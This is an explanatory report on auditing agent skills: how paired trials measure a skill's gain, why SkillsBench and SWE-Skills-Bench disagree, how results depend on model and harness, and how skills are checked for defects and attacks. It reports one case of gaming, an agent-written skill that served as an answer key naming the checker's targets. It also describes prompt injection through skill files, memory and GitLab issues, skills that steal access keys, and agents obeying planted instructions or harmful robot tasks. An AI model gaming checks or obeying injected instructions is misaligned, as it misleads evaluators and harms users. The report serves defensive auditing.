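In a paired trial, a tester runs the same task in the same configuration with and without the skill. The request, input files, installed software, time limit and method of checking the result must match, so that the skill is the only planned difference. Han and colleagues start both runs from identical copies of a container, an isolated environment that holds a project and its software, and first delete any other skills in it.

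The tester also has to decide how the agent gets the skill. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues leave the agent to find it from its description, so a bad description lowers the result. Han and colleagues load the skill with a command at the start, which tests only its contents. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's live trials do both, by running pairs with the skill alone and among other skills.

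A single paired comparison proves little, because results vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks. With one run per task, the overall pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. A skill that seems to add two points in such a test may add nothing, so testers need more tasks, more runs of each task, or both.

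### Skill gain and normalised gain

The skill gain is the result with the skill minus the result without it. If an agent passes 40% of tasks without a skill and 55% with it, the gain is 15 percentage points.

A gain of 15 points means something different to an agent that starts at 80% than to one that starts at 10%. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, a measure they take from research on physics teaching:

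g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

Both results are fractions between 0 and 1. The denominator is the share of tasks that the agent fails without the skill, so g is the share of the possible improvement that the skill achieves.

In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 running in OpenHands, an open-source harness, passed 51.5% of tasks without skills and 67.3% with them. It gained 15.8 points out of a possible 48.5, so g = 15.8 / 48.5, or 32.6%.

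Normalised gain (g) can mislead when an agent already does well without the skill. An increase from 98% to 99% gives a g of 50%, although the agent passes only one more task in a hundred. A fall from 98% to 96% gives −100%, and if the agent passes every task without the skill, g is undefined. Li and colleagues advise reading normalised gain alongside the plain gain.

### SkillsBench: large gains from selected skills

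Li and colleagues received 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87, in eight fields including natural science, finance and office work. They estimate that 81 of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. A program checks each result, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. The researchers ran each task three times with skills and three times without in each of 18 configurations, for 9,396 runs in total.

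The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Every configuration improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. (Ding and colleagues cite an earlier version with 86 tasks and seven configurations, so their figures differ.)

| Configuration | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
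| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |

The largest improvements came where a task depended on a procedure the agents lacked. One task was to analyse hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US financial regulator. No configuration passed it without skills. With a skill that covered where to find the filings, how they are structured and how to compare consecutive quarters, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

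Skills lowered the average result on 13 of the 87 tasks. One of the two largest drops, 7.4 points, was on an exam-scheduling task, where agents followed the skill's general recipe instead of the better approach they had used without it.

In the same harness, GLM 5.1 with skills passed 58.4% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 without them passed 51.5%. A company that compared the models without skills could therefore pay for a stronger model when good skills would have been enough. However, GPT-5.5 was still ahead when both models had skills. This comparison also applies only if someone has already written a suitable skill for each task.

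The source of the skill also mattered. The three configurations that did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with skills they had written themselves gained 18.2 to 24.8 points from the curated ones. One task required the agent to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. A self-written skill included a conversion based on the assumption that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and the key step of the answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens this case as evidence.

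The self-written skill that succeeded most clearly was an answer key for one task. An agent had written it inside the test environment, and it named the components that the checking program would inspect. A paired trial would show a large gain from it. To prevent this in the curated skills, Li and colleagues reject any that contain a task's file names, constants or expected outputs. An auditor who tests a skill on its author's own examples could overestimate its value in the same way.

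### SWE-Skills-Bench: almost no average gain

Han and colleagues built tasks around 98 public software engineering skills, which they chose from a marketplace and paired with real code repositories, one for each skill. For each skill, a model wrote ten requirements describing work that the skill should help with, along with automated checks for each requirement. An agent's score on a requirement is the share of checks that its work passes.

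The study's autumn 2026 revision covers four configurations: GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6 in Codex, and Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Each ran every requirement once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of runs.

The average score rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. In 69% of the pairs the score was the same with and without the skill. About half of these pairs had perfect scores, leaving no room for improvement. In the rest, the agent failed the same number of checks either way.

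Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no statistically significant effect. Some of the 92 may still have a small effect, since ten requirements are too few to detect one reliably.

The most helpful skill, viper-configuration, explains how to use Viper, a library that handles settings for programs written in Go. It raised the average score by 17.7 points, from 59.6% to 77.3%. Without the skill, agents used Viper in 20 of 40 runs. In the others, they often wrote their own code for reading settings. This code passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's checks, for example on which setting takes precedence when two conflict. With the skill, agents used Viper in all 40 runs.

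The most harmful skill, asyncio-patterns, covers Python programs that handle several operations at once. It lowered the average score from 83.2% to 66.2%. Scores fell in all four configurations and on eight of the ten requirements. Han and colleagues blame broad guidance that suited the tasks poorly.

A third skill, github-actions-templates, had no significant effect overall, but it caused a failure when one requirement was to save four files in a folder named "ci". The skill contained a suitable template, but the template's first line gave a different folder. Haiku 4.5 followed the template, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5% because the checks could not find the files. A reviewer could easily approve this skill, since the template is correct for most projects and causes a failure only when a user asks for a different folder.

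### How many of the six effects could be chance

Han and colleagues call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if the skill made no difference. With 98 tests, that threshold can produce about five significant results by chance (98 × 0.05 = 4.9), and the study found six. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other statistical tests and got the same six, but describe no correction for the number of skills tested.

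In November, *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) applied a correction for multiple comparisons to separate tests of each skill in each configuration. The original method gives five significant gains in these tests. None remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts.

The same procedure would also reject all six overall results. If a skill has no effect, each of its ten differences is equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of them that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/1,024, or 0.00195, and a skill can reach it only if all ten differences have the same sign.

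The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and checks whether the kth smallest is no greater than k × 0.05/98 for any k. This limit is 0.00153 for k = 3 and 0.00204 for k = 4, so at least four skills would need the minimum p-value, 0.00195, for any to pass. The next possible p-value, 0.0039, exceeds the limit even for k = 6. But viper-configuration helped on nine requirements, asyncio-patterns hurt on eight, and grafana-dashboards, the other harmful skill, hurt on seven. At most three of the six skills could therefore have reached the minimum, so none passes.

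The effects of viper-configuration and asyncio-patterns are still probably real. Both are large and appeared in all four configurations, and the agents' recorded choice of library explains the gain from the Viper skill. The other four effects are only 3 to 5 points, which is weak grounds for installing or removing a skill. The tiny average gain is a firmer result than any of these labels because it draws on all 3,920 pairs.

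SkillsBench's results hold up better under the same correction. Chettupalli and Dingari found that 21 of the 87 results remained significant, and that the gains also appeared in configurations held out for checking. They estimate that a registry that checks the evidence after each task and can stop early would need about 56 new test tasks to confirm the benefit of a typical helpful skill from SkillsBench, so ten pairs per skill are far too few.

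### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | Curated for high quality | Public skills from a marketplace |
| Tasks | 87 in eight fields | 980 in software engineering |
| Tasks where skills made no difference | Rejected during review | Kept |
| How the agent gets the skill | Finds it from the description | A command loads it |
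| Passing | All checks must succeed | The score is the share of checks passed |
| Models | 15, from small to leading | Three, mostly small |
| Average without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Average gain | 16.6 points | 0.3 points |

Selection probably accounts for much of the gap. Li and colleagues rated public skills for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and these averaged 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for the skills in their benchmark. Reviewers also rejected tasks on which agents did equally well with and without skills. This suits a benchmark that compares how well agents use skills, but it removes many of the cases in which a skill adds nothing. The 16.6 points are therefore an estimate of what good skills add to tasks that call for them, which Li and colleagues call "an optimistic scenario".

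The smaller models explain less of the difference than the field does. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.6, both running in OpenHands, gained 11.5 and 20.6 points. Software engineering gained 11.6 points, the second-smallest gain of the eight fields, compared with 28.8 for natural science. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more about programming from their training. The field doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because 11.6 points is still far more than 0.3.

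The scoring method also affects the measured gain. If a skill helps an agent pass the last of ten checks, the SkillsBench result changes from a fail to a pass, but the score in the other study rises by only ten points. If the skill fixes five checks and leaves one failing, SkillsBench records no improvement.

Two later experiments kept the SkillsBench tasks but changed the skills, which helps to separate the two kinds of selection. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 84 of the tasks. The model passed 51.2% with the curated skills. When it had to search about 34,000 public skills that did not include the curated ones, it passed 38.4%, only 3.0 points more than with no skills. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, did slightly worse when searching the public skills than with no skills.

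Liu and colleagues argue that the curated skills nearly spell out the solutions. For a task about finding days with floods, one skill explained how to download the water levels, another gave the address of the flood thresholds, and a third contained code for counting the days. SkillsBench allows skills to contain expertise about a class of tasks but not answers to a particular task, and skills that fit a task this closely come close to breaking that rule. However, Opus 4.6 opened a skill in only 16% of its runs with the public collection, which partly explains its low result there.

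Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, avoided that problem by telling agents to use the skill they received. For each of the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill, they replaced that skill, in turn, with each of the five most relevant public skills from a collection of 37,596.

| Configuration | No skill | SkillsBench's own skill | Five public skills |
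| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 37.7% to 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 36.2% to 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% to 20.3% |

On average, the public skills gave GPT-5.5 about a third of the gain it got from the benchmark's own skills, and gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly two-thirds. Qwen gained little from either kind. Each task was run three times, so with 23 tasks, one run of one task changes a pass rate by 1.4 points, and small differences in the table mean little. But the results suggest that curation explains only part of the disagreement and that the choice of tasks explains another large part, because public skills can still help on tasks that were chosen because skills help.

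OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models they supplied for both benchmarks, and stronger models may need less help. Chettupalli and Dingari have newer evidence from November 2026, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Three published skills improved both models' results on tasks the researchers had designed, but none of the published maths skills they tried helped either model on a set of mathematics tasks from Google DeepMind. Neither benchmark's average is therefore a good guide to a particular skill, so an auditor has to run paired trials on the work that the skill's users will do.

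### What a gain can consist of

A skill makes the context longer and may lead an agent to work more carefully, regardless of its content. Researchers can test for this with a placebo, an irrelevant skill of about the same length. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no measurable benefit from the data science content of skills written by a model. The pass rate was 67.5% with those skills, 66.9% with advice about office supplies, and 68.3% with no skill.

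In *SkillCenter* (2026), skills retrieved by keyword search never beat the placebo. In tests by Chettupalli and Dingari, however, a placebo raised the pass rate and passed their test for admission to a registry. SkillsBench has no placebo condition, so some of its gain could come from the extra text. The losses from self-written skills suggest that adding text in the form of a skill is not enough to improve performance, but this evidence is inconclusive because agents often failed to find those skills.

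A skill's layout also affects its gain. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks. One version put all the instructions in a single file, and the other had a short SKILL.md that pointed to supporting files. The researchers checked that both contained the same knowledge. The version with separate files led to 17 more passes in 410 matched trials, or 4.1 percentage points. Merging a skill's files after a trial can therefore change its gain, even if the advice stays the same.

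A skill's measured benefit also depends on what the tester counts as success. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry, tested about 500 public skills with 19 models. A model graded each result twice, once for completing the task and once for following the skill's instructions. With skills, Claude Opus 4.8's completion score rose only from 93.3 to 97.5 out of 100, but its score for following instructions rose from 59.8 to 88.0.

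The second increase is partly a result of the method, as Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent without the skill is graded on instructions it has not seen. The increase can still reflect something the user needs. An agent without the expense skill may add up the receipts perfectly, but it cannot know the company's hotel limit or which template the finance department accepts. An auditor who checks only the total could find no gain from the skill, even though the finance department would send back every report made without the skill.

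## Whether a skill can be judged apart from the model that runs it

A skill does nothing until a model reads it. While the expense skill sits on a disk, it cannot cause an error on a hotel bill or save anyone an afternoon of work. A critic could conclude that a skill is useful or dangerous only when an agent uses it, so the package alone contains nothing to audit, and a company should test its agents at work instead of examining the skill files.

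The critic gives good reasons to doubt that an auditor can judge a skill without running a model. Those reasons don't count against the separate claim that a skill needs its own audit, on top of any tests of the model. A model likewise needs a harness to do anything, and nobody concludes that models need no testing. Developers test them in several harnesses and report which ones they used.

Skills need their own audit because one skill can help and another can hurt the same model in the same harness. In SWE-Skills-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code scored 22.0 points higher with viper-configuration and 16.8 points lower with asyncio-patterns. Testing only the model or the harness could not have shown which skill helped and which hurt.

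### The same skills in nine configurations

Cheng and colleagues kept the skills constant and changed the model and harness. In October 2026 they reported results for all 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models, each in three harnesses. Every configuration attempted each task three times with the benchmark's own skills and three times without. They again told the agents to use the skills. The table gives the pass rates without and with skills, and the gain in points.

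| | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1% → 54.0% (+11.9) | 30.7% → 47.9% (+17.2) | 24.1% → 43.7% (+19.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% → 44.4% (+10.3) | 35.6% → 50.2% (+14.6) | 36.4% → 48.3% (+11.9) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% → 6.9% (+4.6) | 3.4% → 17.2% (+13.8) | 13.4% → 24.5% (+11.1) |

Skills helped on average in all nine configurations, but the harness made a large difference. GPT-5.5 gained most in OpenCode but did best in Codex, where it started from a higher pass rate. With the same skills, Qwen3.5-27B passed more than three times as many tasks in OpenCode as in Codex.

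On 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%), the same skills raised the pass rate in at least one configuration and lowered it in at least one other, which the averages do not show.

Chance could account for many of these reversals. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time whether or not it has the skill. Three runs with the skill and three without would give different pass rates 69% of the time. Across nine such configurations, the task would show at least one gain and at least one loss about 95% of the time. A task that agents always pass or always fail cannot produce a false reversal, so the number of reversals expected by chance depends on how consistent the agents were. Cheng and colleagues report no significance test for the 32 tasks.

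One reversal has a clearer explanation because the researchers read the agents' recorded steps. The exam-scheduling task allows several methods, but its skills favour integer programming, which searches for the best combination of whole-number choices. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, one of them using a simpler search method, but ran out of time in all three runs with the skills. In one of the runs that timed out, it set up the integer program wrongly, corrected it and then kept debugging the search until time ran out.

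GPT-5.5 in Codex passed all three runs with the same skills. In one run, its integer-programming solver was also cut short, but the agent switched to a simpler method, kept a workable schedule and checked the final files. An agent could therefore use the skills' advice if it could tell when to stop following it.

### Sign changes between two harnesses

Han and colleagues make a similar claim about their 98 software engineering skills. They ran Kimi K2.6 in both Codex and Claude Code and found that 40 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. This does not prove that the harness decides whether a skill works.

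But skills with no effect would produce the same result. The measured effect of such a skill is rarely exactly zero, because the agent's work varies from run to run. It is about equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative, so two harnesses would disagree on the sign about half the time. About 16 of the 98 skills showed a change of 0.0 in at least one harness, so they had no sign to compare. Half of the remaining 82 is 41, almost exactly the number of sign changes that Han and colleagues observed.

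The researchers also found that a skill's gain in one configuration was a poor predictor of its gain in another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. This could mean that usefulness depends on the configuration, as they conclude, or equally that most of these skills do very little in any configuration, which fits their finding of no significant effect for 92 of the 98.

Better evidence comes from vitest-unit-testing, a skill for testing JavaScript code with the testing tool Vitest. It raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 41.3 points. Without the skill, that agent installed Vitest for only four of the ten requirements and submitted untested code for the other six. With the skill, it installed Vitest and ran the tests every time. The other three configurations already installed Vitest for nine or ten of the requirements without the skill, and none showed a significant change when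 given it.

Harm from a skill can also be specific to one configuration. In github-actions-templates, a template that names the wrong folder lowered Haiku 4.5's average score in Claude Code by 22.8 points over the skill's ten requirements. The same skill changed the average by no more than 2.2 points in the other three configurations. Another skill, asyncio-patterns, lowered the score by 16 to 19 points in all four. An auditor testing a single configuration could have caught the asyncio-patterns problem in any of them, but would have missed the large loss from github-actions-templates in three.

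### Whether skills add less to stronger models

A skill should add less to a stronger model if that model already knows more of what the skill contains. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (June 2026) tests this with SkillAudit, a system that builds tests for any skill. A language model reads the SKILL.md file and devises three tasks based on the skill's stated purpose. The agent sees only the goal of each task, because a task that also spelled out the skill's procedure would give the agent that advice even in the run without the skill.

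The agent attempts each task once with the skill and once without it, in an isolated environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checks both results against the same checklist and scores each by the share of items passed.

The researchers ran SkillAudit on 226 highly ranked public skills from 23 occupational fields, in six configurations. The last column of the table shows the normalised gain, calculated from the averages.

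| Configuration | Score without the skill | Gain | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 in Codex | 0.630 | 0.248 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | 0.647 | 0.207 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 0.718 | 0.185 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.763 | 0.183 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode | 0.794 | 0.130 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.799 | 0.164 | 82% |

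The higher the score without the skill, the smaller the gain from adding it. The correlation is r = −0.90, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the gain is the score with the skills minus the score without them. If every configuration had scored exactly 0.9 with the skills, the gain would be 0.9 minus the no-skill score, and r would be exactly −1. The real scores with the skills were close to this, varying only between about 0.85 and 0.96.

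A skill also has less room to raise scores when the model already does well without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed every checklist item without the skill in 50.3% of the tasks, compared with 23.9% for the older Sonnet 4. No skill could raise the score in those tasks.

The normalised gain allows for this by measuring the share of a model's mistakes that skills correct. That share does not fall as the models get stronger, although six configurations are too few to establish a trend. A company that upgrades its model should still expect its skills to add fewer points, because there are fewer mistakes left to correct.

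GPT-5.4 in Codex gained 0.648 on the 93 tasks where it had scored below 0.5 without the skill, and only 0.034 on the 384 where it had scored above 0.8. This difference is probably exaggerated, because each score comes from a single run. Some of the 93 low scores were bad luck and would have risen on a second attempt even without the skill.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, report the opposite pattern with newer models. They selected 103 pairs of tasks and skills on which the skills helped stronger models more than weak ones. On these pairs, the skills raised the score of GPT-5.6-luna by 31.1 points and lowered that of Gemma-4-E4B, a much weaker model, by 8.8. Across all 607 tasks, however, every model gained a little, and the gains showed no clear pattern by model strength.

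In 86% of the weak models' failed runs with a skill, the agent broke a requirement that the skill already stated, so a reviewer who read those skills would have found nothing missing. When Kimi-K3, a stronger model, rewrote them for weak models, with clearer completion conditions and a final check, Gemma-4-E4B's average score rose from 0.029 to 0.170. The same expertise can therefore need different wording for different models, and an auditor can discover this only by running the models.

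### Existence and exploitability

A harmful line in a skill's files harms nobody until an agent acts on it. SkillAudit therefore separates a risk's existence, meaning that the package contains the risky pattern, from its exploitability, meaning that an agent using the skill actually triggers the pattern.

To establish existence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the whole package and looks for 21 patterns, such as hidden instructions, access to passwords and network requests without a time limit. For each finding, the system then builds a task that should lead an agent to the risky step, runs it and records what the agent does. In the 226 skills the scan reported 241 findings, and the researchers tested them in three configurations:

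| Configuration | Findings confirmed in live trials |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 in Codex | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 53% |

The files were identical for all three agents, so the differences came from the agents. Sonnet 4.6 refused risky steps much more often than the other two. GPT-5.1 more often had a risky path available but didn't complete the step. SkillAudit still counts a risky step that the agent refused against the skill's safety score, because the next user's agent may not refuse.

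A finding can be confirmed without a successful attack. GPT-5.4 triggered 62% of the low-severity findings but only 46% of the high-severity ones. Many low-severity findings are flaws, such as a missing time limit, that an agent can trigger simply by carrying out its task.

Exploitability can depend far more on the agent than on how a malicious skill is written. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested skills that six models wrote around 471 harmful Linux commands. The exploitability rate is the share of attempts in which the agent ran the command or showed that it intended to. Depending on which model wrote the skill, the rate ranged from 95.5% to 96.8% for the Gemini CLI harness and from 67.7% to 76.9% for the Qwen Code harness.

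An auditor can confirm some flaws without a live agent. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, studied mistakes by well-meaning skill developers on ClawHub, a large public registry. They ran attacks on 22 flaws in the skills' own code in an isolated test environment, and 21 of the attacks worked.

A live agent then received 200 skills with suspected flaws, along with outside content containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The agent ran the attacker's command with 48.5% of the skills, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself with only 5.0%.

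Almost all the other attacks succeeded before the skill started. Suppose a travel skill tells the agent to copy a city's name from an email into a command. An attacker writes a shell command where the city should be, and the agent copies that instead. The agent's shell then runs the attacker's command before starting the skill. Fixing the skill's script would not prevent this, because the weakness is in how the harness passes text to the shell. An auditor who recorded only that the attack succeeded would blame the skill for a fault in the harness.

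Reading a skill's files and running its scripts can be enough to reject it. Reviewers don't need to run a model to see that a travel policy gives the wrong hotel limit or that a script sends passwords to a stranger. Approving a skill takes more evidence, because files without faults don't show what an agent will do with them.

### Whether stronger models will refuse bad instructions

The low rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests a more hopeful argument against auditing. Flaws in skills may gradually stop mattering if models keep getting better at recognising bad instructions.

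There is good evidence of progress against prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 2.0% against Opus 5. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic later reported 1.0% for Fable 5.1, which continues the trend.

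The Skill-Inject benchmark is more relevant because it hides malicious instructions in skill files, which an agent is meant to follow. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports that the attacks succeeded 7% to 17% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 57% to 83% of the time against Google's Gemini models. The choice of model matters, but a newer model is not always safer. In the SkillAudit trials, GPT-5.4 triggered more of the flaws than GPT-5.1 in the same harness.

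Stronger models are not always more cautious, and two experiments with newer models help to explain why, although they did not involve skills. In *Bad Memory* (2026), attackers planted instructions in an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never gave away passwords or keys, while the weaker GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku sometimes did. But when the planted instruction was to recommend a particular card, GPT-5.5 obeyed in all ten trials and GPT-5.2 in only four. The paper also warns that a weak model may resist an attack only because it cannot carry it out.

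*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026) tested agents that control physical robots. GPT-6 Astra refused none of the tasks, including openly harmful ones. Attacks succeeded in 72% of cases at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort, because more reasoning made the agent better at completing tasks, harmful or not. Controlling robots differs from office work, but a skill's users can also change the model's reasoning effort.

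Model developers do not report steady progress on refusals either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often.

Some attacks may affect weak and strong models alike. *CONTRA* (2026), which runs skills in simulated environments to provoke harmful behaviour, found similar success rates across most of the models it covered, though one small model, Ministral-3-14b, did notably worse.

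Refusal also cannot help with an honest mistake. If the travel policy lists a hotel limit of 150 euros a night and the company's real limit is 180, the instruction to flag a bill for 170 looks reasonable. A stronger model cannot know the real limit, and may apply the wrong one more consistently than a weaker model would. Stronger models might make it less urgent to audit skills for openly malicious instructions, but someone still has to check details such as the hotel limit.

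### What an audit report must name

Because results depend on the configuration, an audit report must give not just a pass verdict but also the exact model, its effort setting, and the harness and its version. Cheng and colleagues recommend publishing the tasks and configurations behind a skill's results so that users can judge whether the gains apply to them. In *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a benchmark of skills for web development, loading a skill by default slightly lowered results on every model and added 72% to 394% to token costs. The paper therefore recommends loading a skill only where tests with the particular model and project show a benefit.

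The report must also name the other skills present, because skills that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security review and found 612 combinations through which an attacker could misuse an agent (*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*).

In one example, an agent has two skills. The first reads issues (public comments and bug reports) on the code-hosting site GitLab, and the second installs and runs software projects. An attacker posts an issue with instructions to install a project that contains the attacker's code. The agent reads the issue with the first skill, then installs and runs the project with the second. Each skill works as described, and an auditor who examined either one alone could reasonably approve it.

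The researchers tried the combinations with three models in three harnesses, and the attacks succeeded 79.2% of the time on average. Fewer than half of the combinations worked in all three harnesses, and fewer than half with all three models. A test in one configuration would therefore miss some of the combinations that work.

A skill's usefulness also depends on the other skills available and how the agent combines them. In 41 tasks that each came with at least three skills, Cheng and colleagues told agents which skill should produce each file and which later step needed it. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 58.5% of the tasks, compared with 52.0% when it had the same skills and only a general instruction to use them. A report on several skills should therefore include any instructions on how to combine them.

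For the expense skill, a useful entry might read: "Prepared 19 of 20 reports correctly with Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in Claude Code, with the PDF and slide-deck skills installed." It would also give the harness version and the score without the skill. Readers whose company uses a different model would know the result may not apply to them, and a later change to any part of this setup would be a reason to consider testing again.

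No auditor can test every combination of skills and models. Twenty installed skills form 190 pairs, before counting larger groups or different models. The operators of a public registry don't know what else their users have installed, so they can only state what they tested. A company auditing skills for its own staff can test each new skill alongside the ones its staff already use.

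## Defects, vulnerabilities and malicious instructions in published skills

An auditor can find four kinds of fault in a skill. They differ in what the author intended and in who gets hurt.

| Fault | Example | What the author intended | Who gets hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental defect | The expense skill's travel policy gives the wrong hotel limit | To help the user | The user |
| Vulnerability | The expense script installs the newest version of an add-on at every run, so anyone who takes over the add-on can run code on the user's computer | To help the user | The user, once an attacker notices |
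| Deliberate malice | A weather skill fetches the forecast and also steals the user's access keys | To harm the user | The user |
| Harmful purpose | A skill produces convincing receipts for meals that nobody ate | To help the user deceive someone | Other people, here the employer |

*Security in AI agent platforms*, a blog post by the security company ESET, describes a real weather skill that offered forecasts from a free public service. The skill also collected session tokens and API keys, which are codes that give access to online accounts, and sent them to an attacker's server.

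A model benchmark can't reveal any of these faults in a particular skill, because testers normally run the benchmark without the skill installed. If they did install it, an accidental defect could lower the score, but only if a task used the faulty part. The other faults could easily leave the score unchanged. A vulnerability does nothing until an attacker uses it, and the weather skill can give a correct forecast while it steals. The receipt skill would score higher if its forgeries were more convincing. Some benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is relevant to skills like the receipt skill, but installing a skill can change how often the model refuses.

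### Accidental defects in 138,133 skill files

In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 31 automated checks on each of 138,133 different SKILL.md files from 20,556 public code repositories. They based 14 checks on the Agent Skills specification and Claude Code's documentation. These cover the description, the length and content of the instructions, and the use of supporting files. The other 17, based mostly on security and software engineering research, look for problems such as passwords left in the file, commands that delete files without asking, and instructions that work on only one operating system.

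The checks found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files and an average of 2.5 per file. With looser or stricter thresholds for features such as length, the share of files with a defect stayed between 88.8% and 94.6%. The table lists the three most common defects and some of the others.

| Defect | Share of files | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The description does not say when to use the skill | 52.3% | The agent may not open the skill |
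| The instructions repeat the skill's name as a heading | 44.3% | A few wasted tokens |
| The instructions contain too many examples | 32.1% | A longer context |
| The file contains installation notes, change logs, licence text or unfinished notes | 16.8% | A longer context and possible confusion |
| The instructions are too long | 10.4% | A longer context |
| The file contains passwords or the author's file paths, or tells the agent to skip safety checks | 5.8% | Leaked accounts, failed steps or unsafe actions |

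Zhang and colleagues caution against reading the 91.8% as the share of skills that are broken. More than 98% of the files have each of the two mandatory fields, and many of the checks test recommendations rather than requirements. For example, they recommend descriptions of under 250 characters, about a quarter of the maximum length allowed.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether defects hinder reuse by measuring how easily a keyword search could find a skill from its description. They wrote a query for each of 20,000 skills from its metadata, then searched all the descriptions. The right skill ranked first for 88.5% of skills with sound descriptions and 82.6% of those with defective ones. When the queries used only the skill's name and file path, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%.

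The gap is small, and it may be even smaller in practice, because harnesses such as Claude Code let a model choose the skill instead of matching keywords. The researchers didn't test whether the other defects make agents do worse work, but they found user complaints about several of them, including skills that never activated, 28 skills that made an agent take more than four minutes to start, and published skills that contained working API keys. They would fix bad descriptions and unsafe instructions first, then excessive length, then repeated headings.

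Skills over 500 lines averaged 4.76 defects, and those under 50 lines averaged 1.48. Part of this gap comes from the method, since it counts length as a defect and a long file gives the other checks more text to match. Files with a marker of AI authorship averaged 3.23 defects, compared with 2.34 for the rest, and were more than twice as likely to have a safety defect. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because many AI-written files have no marker and careless authors may be more likely to leave one in.

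A model can correct some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old, 200 defective skills and a list of the defects in each. It fixed 58.4% of the defects and rarely introduced new ones, but it fixed none of the instructions to bypass safety checks.

The 31 checks only match patterns in the text, so none of them can detect an incorrect hotel limit. No survey of this size has measured how common such errors are, although they may matter more to many users than anything in the table.

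### How researchers counted vulnerabilities and attacks

A different difficulty in security surveys is that the same line of code can be necessary, careless or hostile. A script may read an access key from the user's computer to log in to a service or to steal the key.

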